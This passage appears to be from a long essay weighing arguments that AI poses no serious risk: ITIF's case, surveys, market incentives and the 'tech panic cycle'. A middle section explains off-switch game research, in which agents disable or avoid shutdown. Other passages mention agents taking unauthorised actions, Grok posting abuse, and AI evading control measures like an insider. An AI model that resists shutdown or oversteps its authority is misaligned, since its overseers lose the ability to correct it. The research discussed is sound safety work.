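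Atkinson next borrowed an argument from Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist, who said that "we generalize from performance to competence" and so overestimate machines. A person who plays chess at grandmaster level can also explain the rules to a child and notice that the building is on fire, so when a program plays well, we assume it can do those things too. Atkinson added that machines and human minds are completely different systems, and that a machine is unlikely ever to match human imagination or adaptability.

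Brooks's warning is sound. Language models can solve a hard problem and then fail an easy one, which is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on impressive demonstrations. But the warning gives much less reassurance about danger, because a machine could lack imagination and still be very good at the few skills that would make it hard to control, such as finding flaws in software.

In his third reason, Atkinson wrote that AI systems are "no different than shovels or tractors", tools in the service of humans. Finally, he argued that even if people did build human-level machines, they would keep control of them, "because we would never build them unless they are largely safe". He thought people treat every technology in the marketplace this way.

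These last two claims do not depend on whether very capable machines arrive in ten years or a hundred.

### The innovation principle

Atkinson advises governments to follow what he calls the innovation principle rather than the precautionary principle. In his view, they should assume that AI will be fundamentally good and address its risks "if and when they arise, rather than slowing the technology". ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) justified this assumption on the grounds that the vast majority of innovations are beneficial and pose little risk. It recommended that policymakers encourage innovation and write targeted remedies if specific problems occur.

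There are good reasons for legislators to wait. They are poor at guessing which harms a new technology will cause, and a rule against the wrong harm still costs money. If they wait, they can see what has gone wrong and write a narrower law.

The argument is weakest where it moves from most innovations to AI in particular. If 99 inventions in 100 are harmless, someone who knows nothing about the next one should bet that it is harmless too, but any specific reason to think it unusual should also count. Thierer allowed for such exceptions when he accepted that prohibition may be right for uranium. The innovation principle doesn't specify what evidence would overturn its presumption, and most of the argument about advanced AI is over whether such evidence exists.

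"If and when they arise" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the state should not restrict a technology until harm appears, or that nobody needs to work on a harm until it appears. Atkinson must have meant only the first, since he asked for money for safer AI even though he described the danger as science fiction at the time. On that reading the principle, like permissionless innovation, is compatible with the weak version of precaution. The two sides would then disagree about laws and tone but agree that research on safer AI should be supported.

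Atkinson adds that AI will make some errors and prevent many others, and that the net result is what matters. This is right for medical diagnosis, where a program that misses 5 tumours in 100 is better than a doctor who misses 10. Weighing errors against gains works when the errors are numerous and separate, because the gains from the other cases can outweigh any one error, but it doesn't work for an error so large that no later successes could make up for it.

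### The argument over dates

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, made much the same argument as Atkinson, but with survey data. He asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 people replied, a response rate of 41 percent. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent in more than 25 years, and 25 percent never. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

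Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied that November in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had taken the survey himself and answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, so he had counted one of the best-known worriers as unworried. Dafoe and Russell noted that he could as easily have reported that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, and that by his logic we should ignore any catastrophic climate change more than 25 years away.

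They were right about the survey. We can't judge danger from a date alone, and Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Their historical example is weaker. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But physicists have also promised fusion power for decades without delivering it. The example is still a reason to discount the 25 percent who answered "never".

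Etzioni had also complained that prophets of doom forget the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell answered that this is like accusing nuclear engineers who analyse meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity. The comparison is also Russell's best answer to the charge of Luddism. Replying to ITIF the year before, he and Tegmark had objected that Atkinson mistook researchers' altruism for "Luddite-induced paranoia", but their argument relied mainly on the eminence of the people he accused. The nuclear comparison holds whether or not the researchers are eminent, because working out how a reactor could melt down is part of the job of building reactors and doesn't make an engineer an opponent of the technology.

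ITIF could use the same example, however, because public fear and heavy regulation helped stall nuclear power in several countries, which then burned more coal and gas. The comparison supports research into meltdowns, but it does not show that every public warning or rule about nuclear power did good.

Etzioni replied the same month. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not respond to the nuclear comparison and wrote that time would tell.

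### The off switch

A shovel does nothing when its owner puts it down. If AI is a tool in that sense, people can deal with a dangerous machine by switching it off. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that we might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though he did not find this very comforting.

Some people have since argued that a machine would have no reason to resist being switched off unless someone had programmed it to preserve itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined that claim mathematically. Russell was one of its four authors, and a footnote about the dispute refers to comments at ITIF in 2015, apparently from the June panel.

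Suppose that a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and that its program ranks plans by how likely they are to succeed. If somebody might switch the robot off on the way, a plan that begins by disabling the off switch is slightly more likely to succeed, so the program ranks it higher. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot needs no built-in survival instinct, malice or consciousness for this to happen.

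Atkinson had described the same kind of failure on a smaller scale when he discussed bias. An algorithm may discriminate, he explained, although nobody intended it and the technology is not malicious, because it follows its instructions or learns from flawed data. The coffee robot also follows its instructions, but it can act on its surroundings, including the people who might correct it.

As a remedy, Russell (2017) proposed three design principles in conference slides. The robot's only objective is to realise human values, it begins uncertain about what those values are, and it treats human behaviour as the best evidence about them.

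His book *Human Compatible* (2019) has a worked example, which Neth (2025) reproduces in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. A robot assistant is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. It does not know how much she would like the hotel. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, and every value in that range is equally likely. The robot has three options:

- If it books at once, the average result is halfway between −40 and +60, which is 10.
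- If it switches itself off, nothing happens, and the result is 0.
- If it proposes the booking and waits, she approves when the value is positive, which has a probability of 60 percent and an average value of 30. Otherwise she stops the robot, and the result is 0. The average is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

The robot does best by asking, which gains 8 points over booking at once. The gain comes from the bad bookings that its owner prevents, which have a probability of 40 percent and would leave her 20 points worse off on average (0.4 × 20 = 8). A robot that maximises her benefit therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, because it learns something when she presses the switch.

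Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general case. Let U be the value of the action to the human, and let Δ be the advantage of asking over the robot's next best option. If the human always chooses correctly, then

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }.

The left term in the brackets is what the robot gains by asking rather than switching itself off, and the right term is what it gains by asking rather than acting. In the hotel example they are 18 and 8, so Δ is 8. Neither term can be negative, and both are above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

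The robot's incentive to ask shrinks as it becomes more confident. If the booking is worth between −10 and +90, the robot gets 40 by acting and 40.5 by asking. Neth shows that a small chance of error by the owner is then enough to reverse the result. The robot does better by booking without asking if there is more than about a 1.2 percent chance that the owner's answer does not reflect her real preference, because she misspoke or deceived herself. The same calculation gives a limit of about 31 percent for the first robot, which is less confident and so benefits from asking even when its owner errs more often.

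A machine should sometimes keep a person from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that if a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But it is hard to write a rule that keeps a toddler from switching the car off without also stopping an adult whom the car mistakes for a toddler.

Later researchers have found more conditions under which the result fails. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people reason imperfectly, a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch, so designers should not use learning methods that ignore uncertainty. In *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues, again including Russell, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. They found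 that a machine with private information may avoid shutdown even when it is helping a perfectly rational person. Neth adds that the theorem covers only machines that maximise expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs correctly, and he doubts that anyone can build such a machine.

This is ordinary engineering done on paper. The researchers stated a requirement, proposed a design, proved that it works under certain assumptions, and then looked for assumptions under which it fails. Neth points out that even people who think existential risk is remote should want machines they can switch off.

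The game describes an idealised agent that calculates utilities, and Neth concedes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to such a calculation. The game therefore does not show that present AI systems will resist their operators. Whether they do has to be settled by tests and incident reports, and the unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026 have made it a practical concern. The game does refute the idea that a machine would have to hate us or become conscious before it resisted. Atkinson may be right that AI will remain a tool, but if so, it will be partly because engineers worked out how to keep it one.

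### Safety in the marketplace

There is a serious argument behind Atkinson's claim that nobody would build an unsafe machine, though the claim sounds naive. A machine that ignores its instructions is a bad product, and buyers avoid products that hurt them. Courts make manufacturers pay damages, and a company with a reputation for accidents loses customers to a more careful rival.

The best evidence for this comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It compares four makers of self-driving cars. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously, has the best safety record and leads the market. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and prepared to close. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla faces lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators,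 and it is not yet clear how it will fare. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the companies' success depended on safety, and that seems right for Cruise at least.

But a regulator revoked Cruise's licence. The market rewarded Waymo under rules that let officials take an unsafe competitor off the road. Narayanan and Kapoor call the role of regulation "small but helpful". That may understate it, because the threat of losing a licence affects a company even when no official carries it out.

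Narayanan and Kapoor also list many industries in which competition made products or workplaces more dangerous, including steamboats, mines, meatpacking, garment factories and early aviation. Customers could not see how safe a product was, and workers could not judge a factory before taking a job there. Companies saved money on safety while other people bore the consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor report that these races to cut safety ended once regulation made the companies bear the consequences themselves, through inspections, liability or labels.

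These examples show that Atkinson's argument holds when the person harmed is the buyer or can sue, and when everyone can tell which product did the harm. This is usually clear with cars. It is much less clear with social media, the contrasting case in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay. It is hard to prove that a particular feed made a particular teenager ill, so the company rarely pays.

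General-purpose AI is more like social media than cars in how customers respond to unsafe products. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives the example of Grok, the social network X's AI. In July 2025, X released an untested update of Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. X took it down briefly and then put it back, and millions of people kept asking it for facts.

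Atkinson's sentence says "we", but individual companies decide what to build. Humanity as a whole would not build a machine that was likely to destroy it. A company might, because it weighs its own profit against only its own share of the harm, and a competitor may be about to release something similar. ITIF itself appeals to competitive pressure when it warns that a ban on superintelligence would give China the advantage. If a rival's progress is a good reason not to stop, some executives will also think it a good reason not to spend another six months on testing.

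Companies can also learn from their competitors' accidents. Cruise failed after its cars had hurt someone, and its rivals could learn from that. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this may not help if a company is so large that its failure "might take down civilization with it". They propose keeping any one company from becoming that powerful, which goes well beyond leaving safety to the market.

### The tool view in 2025

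Narayanan and Kapoor have also written the best current version of the tool argument. Unlike Atkinson, they accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They deny that this must lead to a loss of control, because a capable system is dangerous only if it also has power, meaning the ability to change its surroundings. They argue that humans are powerful because of their technology, not their brains, which have hardly changed since prehistory. They conclude that people with AI tools will stay ahead of AI alone in most work. For instance, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

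Narayanan and Kapoor see the main task as stopping AI systems from acquiring power, and they borrow methods for this from other kinds of engineering. Under the rule of "least privilege", an assistant that answers customers' letters has no access to the company's bank account. Circuit breakers halt a system when it passes a set limit, and designers can make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every step, because a bored reviewer soon approves everything without checking. They expect businesses to adopt such controls because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone", but they also want regulation to fill the gaps.

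Narayanan and Kapoor support Brooks's point with better evidence than Atkinson had. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. They infer that where errors could do serious harm, people will adopt AI slowly and have time to find its faults.

The AI Futures Project objects that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users, not on hospitals' purchasing committees. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions deciding to adopt it. This is good evidence about access, but it does not show how much the doctors relied on the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor had noted that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

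The AI Futures Project also argues that controls are not enough without alignment, the work of giving a system goals that match people's intentions. It compares the problem to security at an intelligence agency. Passwords and restricted access will stop most thieves, but the agency also has to ask whether its own staff are working for the enemy, because a capable insider will find a way around them. The project agrees that controls are valuable while AI is near the human level, but doubts that AI will stay there. It expects AI to begin improving itself rapidly within 2 to 10 years, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to increase gradually. Most of their other disagreements follow from this one.

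Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) questions the word "normal", objecting that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. No one fully understands how a large language model arrives at its answers, so its owner has less basis than a shovel's owner for predicting what it will do in a new situation. Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review new work, approves of the essay that calls AI "normal" but says its argument does not extend to laws about present harms, such as deepfakes. A legislator who accepts the tool view could still vote for such laws.

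Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle it. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth until astronomers took more measurements. The AI Futures Project thinks the category is confused and fears that policymakers will use it as an excuse to ignore the danger, as many did with Covid in early 2020. The asteroid is also a strange example for anyone who wants to spend less on speculative risks, because astronomers could rule out the collision only by continuing to observe it.

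## The 2023 "tech panic cycle" and the argument from past false alarms

On 1 May 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, ITIF's Center for Data Innovation published *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023), a general explanation of why people keep believing things like the five myths on Atkinson's list. Grady and Castro argued that fear of a new technology rises, peaks and fades in a predictable "tech panic cycle", and that fear of generative AI (software that produces new text, images or music from a short request) was partway through it. An open letter had just asked AI developers to pause. Grady and Castro instead wanted legislators to pass no new law aimed directly at generative AI until the panic was over.

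The 2023 "tech panic cycle" paper criticizes public warnings and legal limits but does not object to safety research. It describes researchers who were finding risks in language models and testing ways to reduce them, for example by filtering the training data or by attacking a model to see where it fails. It argues that a Google employee's claim that a chatbot had become sentient crowded out this more serious discussion.

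### The four stages

In the stage that Grady and Castro call "trusting beginnings", only inventors and specialists know the technology well, and few people fear it. Then critics raise the alarm. During "rising panic", politicians repeat the fears in hearings and draft laws, threatened industries join in, and journalists compete for the most frightening headline. The fears fade once people use the technology and notice that the predicted harms have not come. Finally, society moves on, and the critics turn to a newer technology. In May 2023, Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the stage of rising panic, with the "height of hysteria" still to come.

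The think-tank critique is most convincing when it corrects particular claims. The campaign group Access Now claimed that Microsoft trained a voice generator by secretly listening to people's calls, when Microsoft had used a public collection of recordings. A senator wrongly said that ChatGPT had decided to teach itself chemistry. A Vice headline warned that AI would affect the jobs of 80 percent of American workers, but the research behind it found that about 80 percent of workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected.

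Grady and Castro were sometimes careless in their own checking too. The linguist Noam Chomsky had claimed that chatbots would misread the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to". Grady and Castro replied that ChatGPT recognises both meanings, but according to their endnote they had asked it only about "John is too stubborn", leaving out "to talk to", the words on which the example depends.

The model predates generative AI. Grady and Castro credit the stages and the diagram to ITIF's *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), which Castro wrote with Alan McQuinn and which presented the cycle as a counterpart to the research firm Gartner's "hype cycle". The four stages had the same names, as ITIF's *New Report Illustrates How Overheated Rhetoric Creates a 'Privacy Panic Cycle'* (2015) shows, but the examples were the portable camera, the transistor, radio tags, drones and Google Glass, which had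 a built-in camera. Thierer spoke at the launch, according to Technology Liberation Front's *New ITIF Study on "Privacy Panics"* (2015).

Google Glass fits the cycle badly because Google withdrew the product before fears about it had subsided. ITIF reported that seven in ten consumers said they would not use it because of privacy, and counted this as a harm caused by panic. Perhaps the public rejected a useful device, but it may also have understood what it would be like to talk to someone whose glasses could film the conversation.

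### Books, records and films

Grady and Castro tell three histories to show that the cycle repeats. The strongest is about novels. In 1884 The Boston Globe reported that two fourteen-year-old boys had run away from home after reading dime novels, which were cheap adventure stories. Another newspaper blamed "sentimental novels" for the suicide of a girl whose father had forbidden her to receive attention from young men. Few people now blame novels for such things. By the early 1950s a Vancouver newspaper complained that a third of British children could not read, and blamed films, television and radio.

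Some of the alarm about recorded music was even sillier. In the 1920s, American newspapers ran headlines blaming jazz for suicides and murder, and a physician in Heidelberg blamed it for tooth decay. Grady and Castro point out that much of this was fear of Black music. But they also count musicians' fears for their jobs as unfounded, because live music survived. Live music did survive, but sound films put thousands of cinema musicians out of work within a few years. In 1942 the American musicians' union banned its members from making records, and it ended the ban in return for royalties.

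Such alarms are hard to score as true or false because a single essay can contain both true and false claims. The composer John Philip Sousa wrongly predicted that records would ruin amateur singing and even weaken soldiers' spirit. In the same essay, he complained that record companies copied composers' work without paying for it, which Grady and Castro accept as a legitimate concern. Congress gave American composers a royalty on such copies in 1909.

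The best example of a change of mind is Herbert Samuel's view of film. In 1916, as British Home Secretary, he blamed a rise in juvenile delinquency largely on "demoralising cinematograph films". In 1932, when he was Home Secretary again, he told Parliament that the cinema prevented more crime than it caused.

Grady and Castro write that policymakers of the past were unlikely to do much to restrict such technologies, yet their own history of film describes many restrictions. British censors had two rules in 1913 and seven by 1926, and they banned the gangster film *The Public Enemy*. Hollywood's Production Code required films to promote good behaviour. In the 1980s Parliament made it illegal to supply a video that the censors had not approved. So nobody can say how much people calmed down because they got used to film and how much because censors removed the scenes that had upset them. The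 rules kept adults from seeing films that now look tame, but they did not stop film from becoming one of the most popular entertainments of the century.

### A psychologist's version of the cycle

The Cambridge psychologist Amy Orben describes another four-stage cycle in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). The paper opens with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Parents today would be happy for their children to listen to radio plays.

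In Orben's first stage, society becomes worried about a technology. Politicians then take up the worry for publicity and ask scientists to find answers. The scientists have no general theory left over from the previous technology, so they start from scratch and ask again about addiction and violence. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and society worries about that instead.

ITIF interviewed Amy Orben on its podcast in 2020 (*Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben*), and some of the history she describes supports ITIF's case. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. His work helped bring in laws restricting comics, but teenagers continued to be aggressive. Grady and Castro fear hasty laws like these that target the wrong cause.

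But Orben disagrees with them about how panics end. In the tech panic cycle, people calm down because they discover that the fear was false. Orben finds that evidence did not settle the worries about radio, comics, television or video games, and that people moved on to the next thing. If she is right, we can learn very little from the end of a panic about whether the alarm was correct. She also wants a different remedy, faster and better-organised research, because slow research delays the policies that would make new technologies benefit society.

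### How the answer depends on what is counted

The argument from past panics deserves a more careful version than Grady and Castro's. A legislator who hears an alarm about a technology she does not understand can still ask how often such alarms have been right. If nearly all alarms about new media were wrong, and this one has the same features (worried experts, threatened trades, excited newspapers), she should start by assuming it is probably wrong too. Being told that AI is unique should not move her much, since people have said that about earlier technologies. Newspapers once accused bicycles of driving people insane, yet Tristan Harris, a former technologist who campaigns against social media, has claimed that nobody got upset when bicycles appeared.

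Judging a new alarm by past ones is a sound method. Forecasters do better when they start from how often similar things have happened, and people absorbed in one case tend to forget this step. But it is hard to decide which past cases are similar.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the legislator lists 20 alarms about media, such as novels, jazz and comics, and judges that one was right. She gives the alarm about AI a 5 percent chance of being right. A colleague lists 10 alarms about industrial products, such as asbestos and leaded petrol, and judges that six were right, which gives 60 percent. In their combined list, seven of 30 alarms were right, or about 23 percent.

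Suppose a laboratory reports a result that would be four times as likely if the alarm were right as if it were wrong. Everyone should then multiply their odds that the alarm is right by four. The first legislator's odds go from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of 17 percent.

| Past alarms counted | Right | Before the result | After the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media | 1 of 20 | 5% | 17% |
| Both lists | 7 of 30 | 23% | 55% |
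| Industrial products | 6 of 10 | 60% | 86% |

The three reasoned correctly from the same laboratory result but still disagree widely because they began with different lists. More evidence would eventually bring their views closer together. Until then, arguing about which list AI belongs on means arguing about what AI is like, and the appeal to history was supposed to let the legislator avoid that argument.

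Even if an alarm is unlikely to be right, the case for acting on it also depends on how much would be lost if it were. The argument from past panics addresses only the likelihood. A 5 percent chance that novels corrupt the young would justify very little, but Soares had used the same figure when he spoke of human extinction.

### Is AI like a novel?

All three of Grady and Castro's histories come from the creative sector. They justify this by saying that generative AI, like books, records and films, has many uses, offers new kinds of content, and makes content much cheaper. That reasonably described what most people did with ChatGPT in early 2023.

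A book can do harm only through its readers, and the same was nearly true of a chatbot that could only print text. Grady and Castro relied on this when they corrected an executive who had compared ChatGPT to "A.I. agents" spreading disinformation. They replied that any disinformation would come from the humans using it. Companies now sell AI agents that run programs and send messages without a person approving each step, and some of these agents have taken actions that nobody authorised. Because novels can't act on their own, their history offers no guidance about this.

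Similar reports of harm can have different causes, even when the harm works through a reader's mind. When a Belgian man killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot, Grady and Castro compared the news reports with the old stories about novels and suicide. They were right that one death does not prove a cause, but a chatbot, unlike a novel, can reply to someone who mentions suicide and encourage him. Families have since sued AI companies over similar deaths.

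### Alarms that were right

The European Environment Agency (EEA) report that Maynard cited against ITIF describes cases where early warnings proved right. Its second volume is *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). Asbestos is the worst case. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* puts the deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, in the hundreds of thousands. The second volume has a chapter on leaded petrol, which public-health scientists objected to when it was new in the 1920s. Most countries went on selling it for another half-century or more.

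Governments acted on ozone-destroying chemicals in time to prevent most of the damage. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 onwards avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Because those harms never happened, someone who judged the warning only by what followed might mistake it for another needless panic.

The same problem affects the fear that the millennium bug would make computers fail when the year changed from 1999 to 2000. Very little went wrong, and edie mentions it as a possible false alarm for the EEA to examine. Programmers had spent years repairing the software, which may be why there were so few failures. But some countries that had done far less also had few failures, which suggests that much of the money was wasted. The danger was probably real but overestimated, and a simple count of true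 and false alarms can't record that.

Grady and Castro partly accept this point. They write that when a feared harm failed to appear, the risk may still have been real, because society and markets "often adapted to mitigate risks". If so, an alarm that faded was not necessarily false, and they need to argue for their lesson that "the sky is not falling" separately in each case.

The fact that no alarm about human extinction has ever come true is weak evidence about the next one, because nobody would be left to record an alarm that did. Imagine a thousand planets, each of which receives and ignores one extinction warning that has a one in ten chance of being right. On about a hundred of them, everyone dies. On the other nine hundred, historians correctly write that every extinction alarm in their history has been false, and they would write the same if the danger had been zero. Their record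 isn't evidence for the next alarm either. This argument applies only to extinction, since people survive smaller disasters and can count them. If someone predicts that AI will first cause a series of lesser catastrophes, the historical record can be used to test that prediction.

The source of a warning may help predict whether it is true. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Allan Mazur of Syracuse University studied 31 controversies from 1948 to 1971, choosing old cases because many had since been resolved. The cases included asbestos, thalidomide and the flavouring MSG, as described in Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* Mazur found that warnings from scientists doing conventional work at orthodox institutions proved true more than twice as often as warnings from officials or citizen advocates.

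Mazur's test is more useful than the pattern of a panic, which looks much the same whether the warning is true or false. Its results for AI are mixed. Many of the people who warn about AI are scientists at leading universities, but open letters and interviews are not conventional scientific work. Under the test, a published experiment in which a model misbehaves should carry more weight than another letter signed by the same people.

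### The European review of false alarms

A list of disasters that people ignored proves little by itself, because its compilers went looking for disasters. The EEA knew this and, while preparing its first volume in 2001, asked industry representatives for cases in which government precautions had turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. For the second volume, it commissioned a proper search for such cases.

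Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked for "regulatory false positives". A case counted if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 percent), that the risk did not exist. They compiled 88 candidate cases by searching the literature for cases described as over-regulation or a health scare and by interviewing experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They then checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies, using national reviews where no international one existed and journal articles where there was neither.

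Only four of the 88 cases qualified as false alarms. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, which it did not. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin. American regulators were slow to allow food irradiation, which kills germs. In 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu.

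About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. Hansen and Tickner thought the evidence was still unsettled for another third, including mobile phones. In most of the rest, the government had never regulated, the critics had looked at only one of several risks, or the dispute was about a remedy that created risks of its own. Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false positives is "misplaced".

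The swine flu case is the most instructive for AI. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. New strains had always led to major epidemics before, so officials had good reason to worry. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinate 200 million people. About 40 million had received the vaccine when it became clear that no epidemic was coming, and the programme caused some deaths. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed his idea. He took the warning seriously, but he saw that making the vaccine was cheap and reversible, unlike injecting it into everyone. Research on AI safety is like making the vaccine, in that it is a cheap and reversible way to prepare.

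#### Criticisms of the review

The count of four has drawn fair criticism. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, examined an earlier version of the study and objected that its criteria count uncertain risks as "real". For example, regulators often assume the worst when they estimate exposure to a chemical, and Cox says the study treated these cautious assumptions as true values. Such a method would find few false alarms even if there were many.

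If half of the unsettled cases eventually prove harmless, the number of false positives will rise from four to about 18.

The Scientific Alliance, a Cambridge group critical of environmental campaigners, complained in an article on Cambridge Network that the definition excludes any alarm that did not lead to regulation. The complaint is a good one, because a false warning can do harm without any law, as Atkinson had said about warnings in general. British parents vaccinated fewer of their children against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) because of a scare linking the vaccine to autism, although health agencies went on recommending it. The Alliance also wrote that the review lists the MMR vaccine among the unsettled cases, but Hansen and Tickner call it an unregulated alarm and report that large studies found no link with autism.

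Four in 88 also can't be read as the error rate of precautionary laws, because critics had already singled out the 88 cases as mistakes. Calculating that rate would require a list of all precautionary laws, including the ones nobody complained about. The review shows that critics of regulation are often wrong when they call an alarm false, which is a narrower finding than the one Hansen and Tickner draw from it.

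The review also differs in subject from the tech panic cycle, because Hansen and Tickner counted mistaken laws while Grady and Castro mostly counted mistaken warnings. Hansen and Tickner would have excluded most of the fuss over novels and jazz, since governments seldom regulated them. Grady and Castro give advice about laws, but even if their histories prove that newspapers exaggerate, they do not show that governments usually regulate harmless things.

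### Does fear fall as use spreads?

If the panic cycle is right, people should worry less about a technology as they get used to it, and polls can test this. ITIF applied this test to privacy in *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of the Privacy Panic Cycle* (2016). The Pew Research Center had asked Americans about six ways of trading personal information for some benefit, and people were happier with familiar ones, such as shop loyalty cards, than with newer ones, such as smart thermostats. In 2016, 54 percent accepted workplace cameras that guard against theft, compared with 15 percent in a 2005 survey.

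ITIF admitted that the surveys used different methods. The questions about loyalty cards also differed. In 2004 a pollster asked whether people worried about how much supermarkets knew, and in 2016 Pew asked whether they would accept a card that saved them money, which a worried person might also do.

Pew has repeatedly asked the same question about AI, and the results do not yet fit the cycle. The share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It jumped to 52 percent in August 2023 and was still 50 percent in June 2025, although the share who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18 to 34 percent over those last two years. The question covers every kind of concern, from lost jobs to fake videos, so it does not measure how many people fear extinction.

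A defender of the cycle can correctly answer that two years is too short by Grady and Castro's own dates. They date the panic over cheap books from around 1817 into the twentieth century, and Samuel took 16 years to change his mind about the cinema. But if the cycle's stages can last anywhere from a few years to a century, almost any poll is compatible with it.

Falling fear would not show that the alarm had been false, either. Scientific American's *Why Do White Men and Scientists Tend to Downplay the Risks* notes that coal power has killed far more people than nuclear power, yet hardly anyone fears coal plants, because we tend not to fear what is familiar. *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, from the American Council on Science and Health, a well-known critic of health scares, finds that whether people banned a product or forgot about it generally depended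 on its place in their daily lives, not the size of the risk. Castro himself gave the same warning in *The Sky is Not Falling* (2015), where one slide is titled "Poll Numbers Should Not Drive Policymaking".

That is good advice, and it is hard to reconcile with telling legislators to wait for the final stage of the cycle, which by definition arrives when the public has stopped worrying. Legislators deciding whether a law is needed would do better to look at accidents and test results, which might show that a law is unnecessary while the public is still frightened, or urgent after everyone has calmed down.

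Waiting also has a drawback that Grady and Castro leave out. Orben thinks the precautionary principle is too extreme for new technologies because it neglects their benefits. But she also cites David Collingridge, who observed in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are plain, people have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Her example is the British attempt to keep children away from online pornography. So many adults were already using the internet freely that age checks would have required building databases of highly sensitive information about them.

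## The 2024 "AI technopanic" paper: rhetoric, media and money

Grady and Castro expected fear of AI to fade as people got used to it. A year later, in a May 2024 paper for the Abundance Institute, Weiss-Blatt and colleagues reprinted Grady and Castro's curve of rising and falling panic and asked who was sustaining the fear. They blame people who use frightening language about extinction, journalists who repeat it, and donors and companies that gain from it. They worry that frightened politicians will pass rules that "chill or cancel beneficial innovation".

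Most of the paper is about public warnings and the legal limits they might lead to. But it comes closer to attacking safety research than ITIF did, because it describes research on "AI safety" and "AI alignment" as a field that wealthy donors built up to promote an ideology of apocalypse. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues do not dispute any particular result from that research or ask anyone to stop it.

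The paper also concedes that calling something a technopanic does not mean the technology is harmless, that AI can pose "real threats", and that many critics have argued "in a levelheaded fashion". The label is therefore meant to describe how people argue, so it could apply to someone who argues badly for a true conclusion.

### The signs of a technopanic

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues give four signs of a technopanic in a piece of writing. The writer may use religious language about godlike machines and the end times, or keep mentioning films such as *The Terminator* and then show sympathy for violence or uprisings against the machines. The writer may also call for sweeping controls, such as surveillance of research, military action or global government, or ignore the costs of these recommendations.

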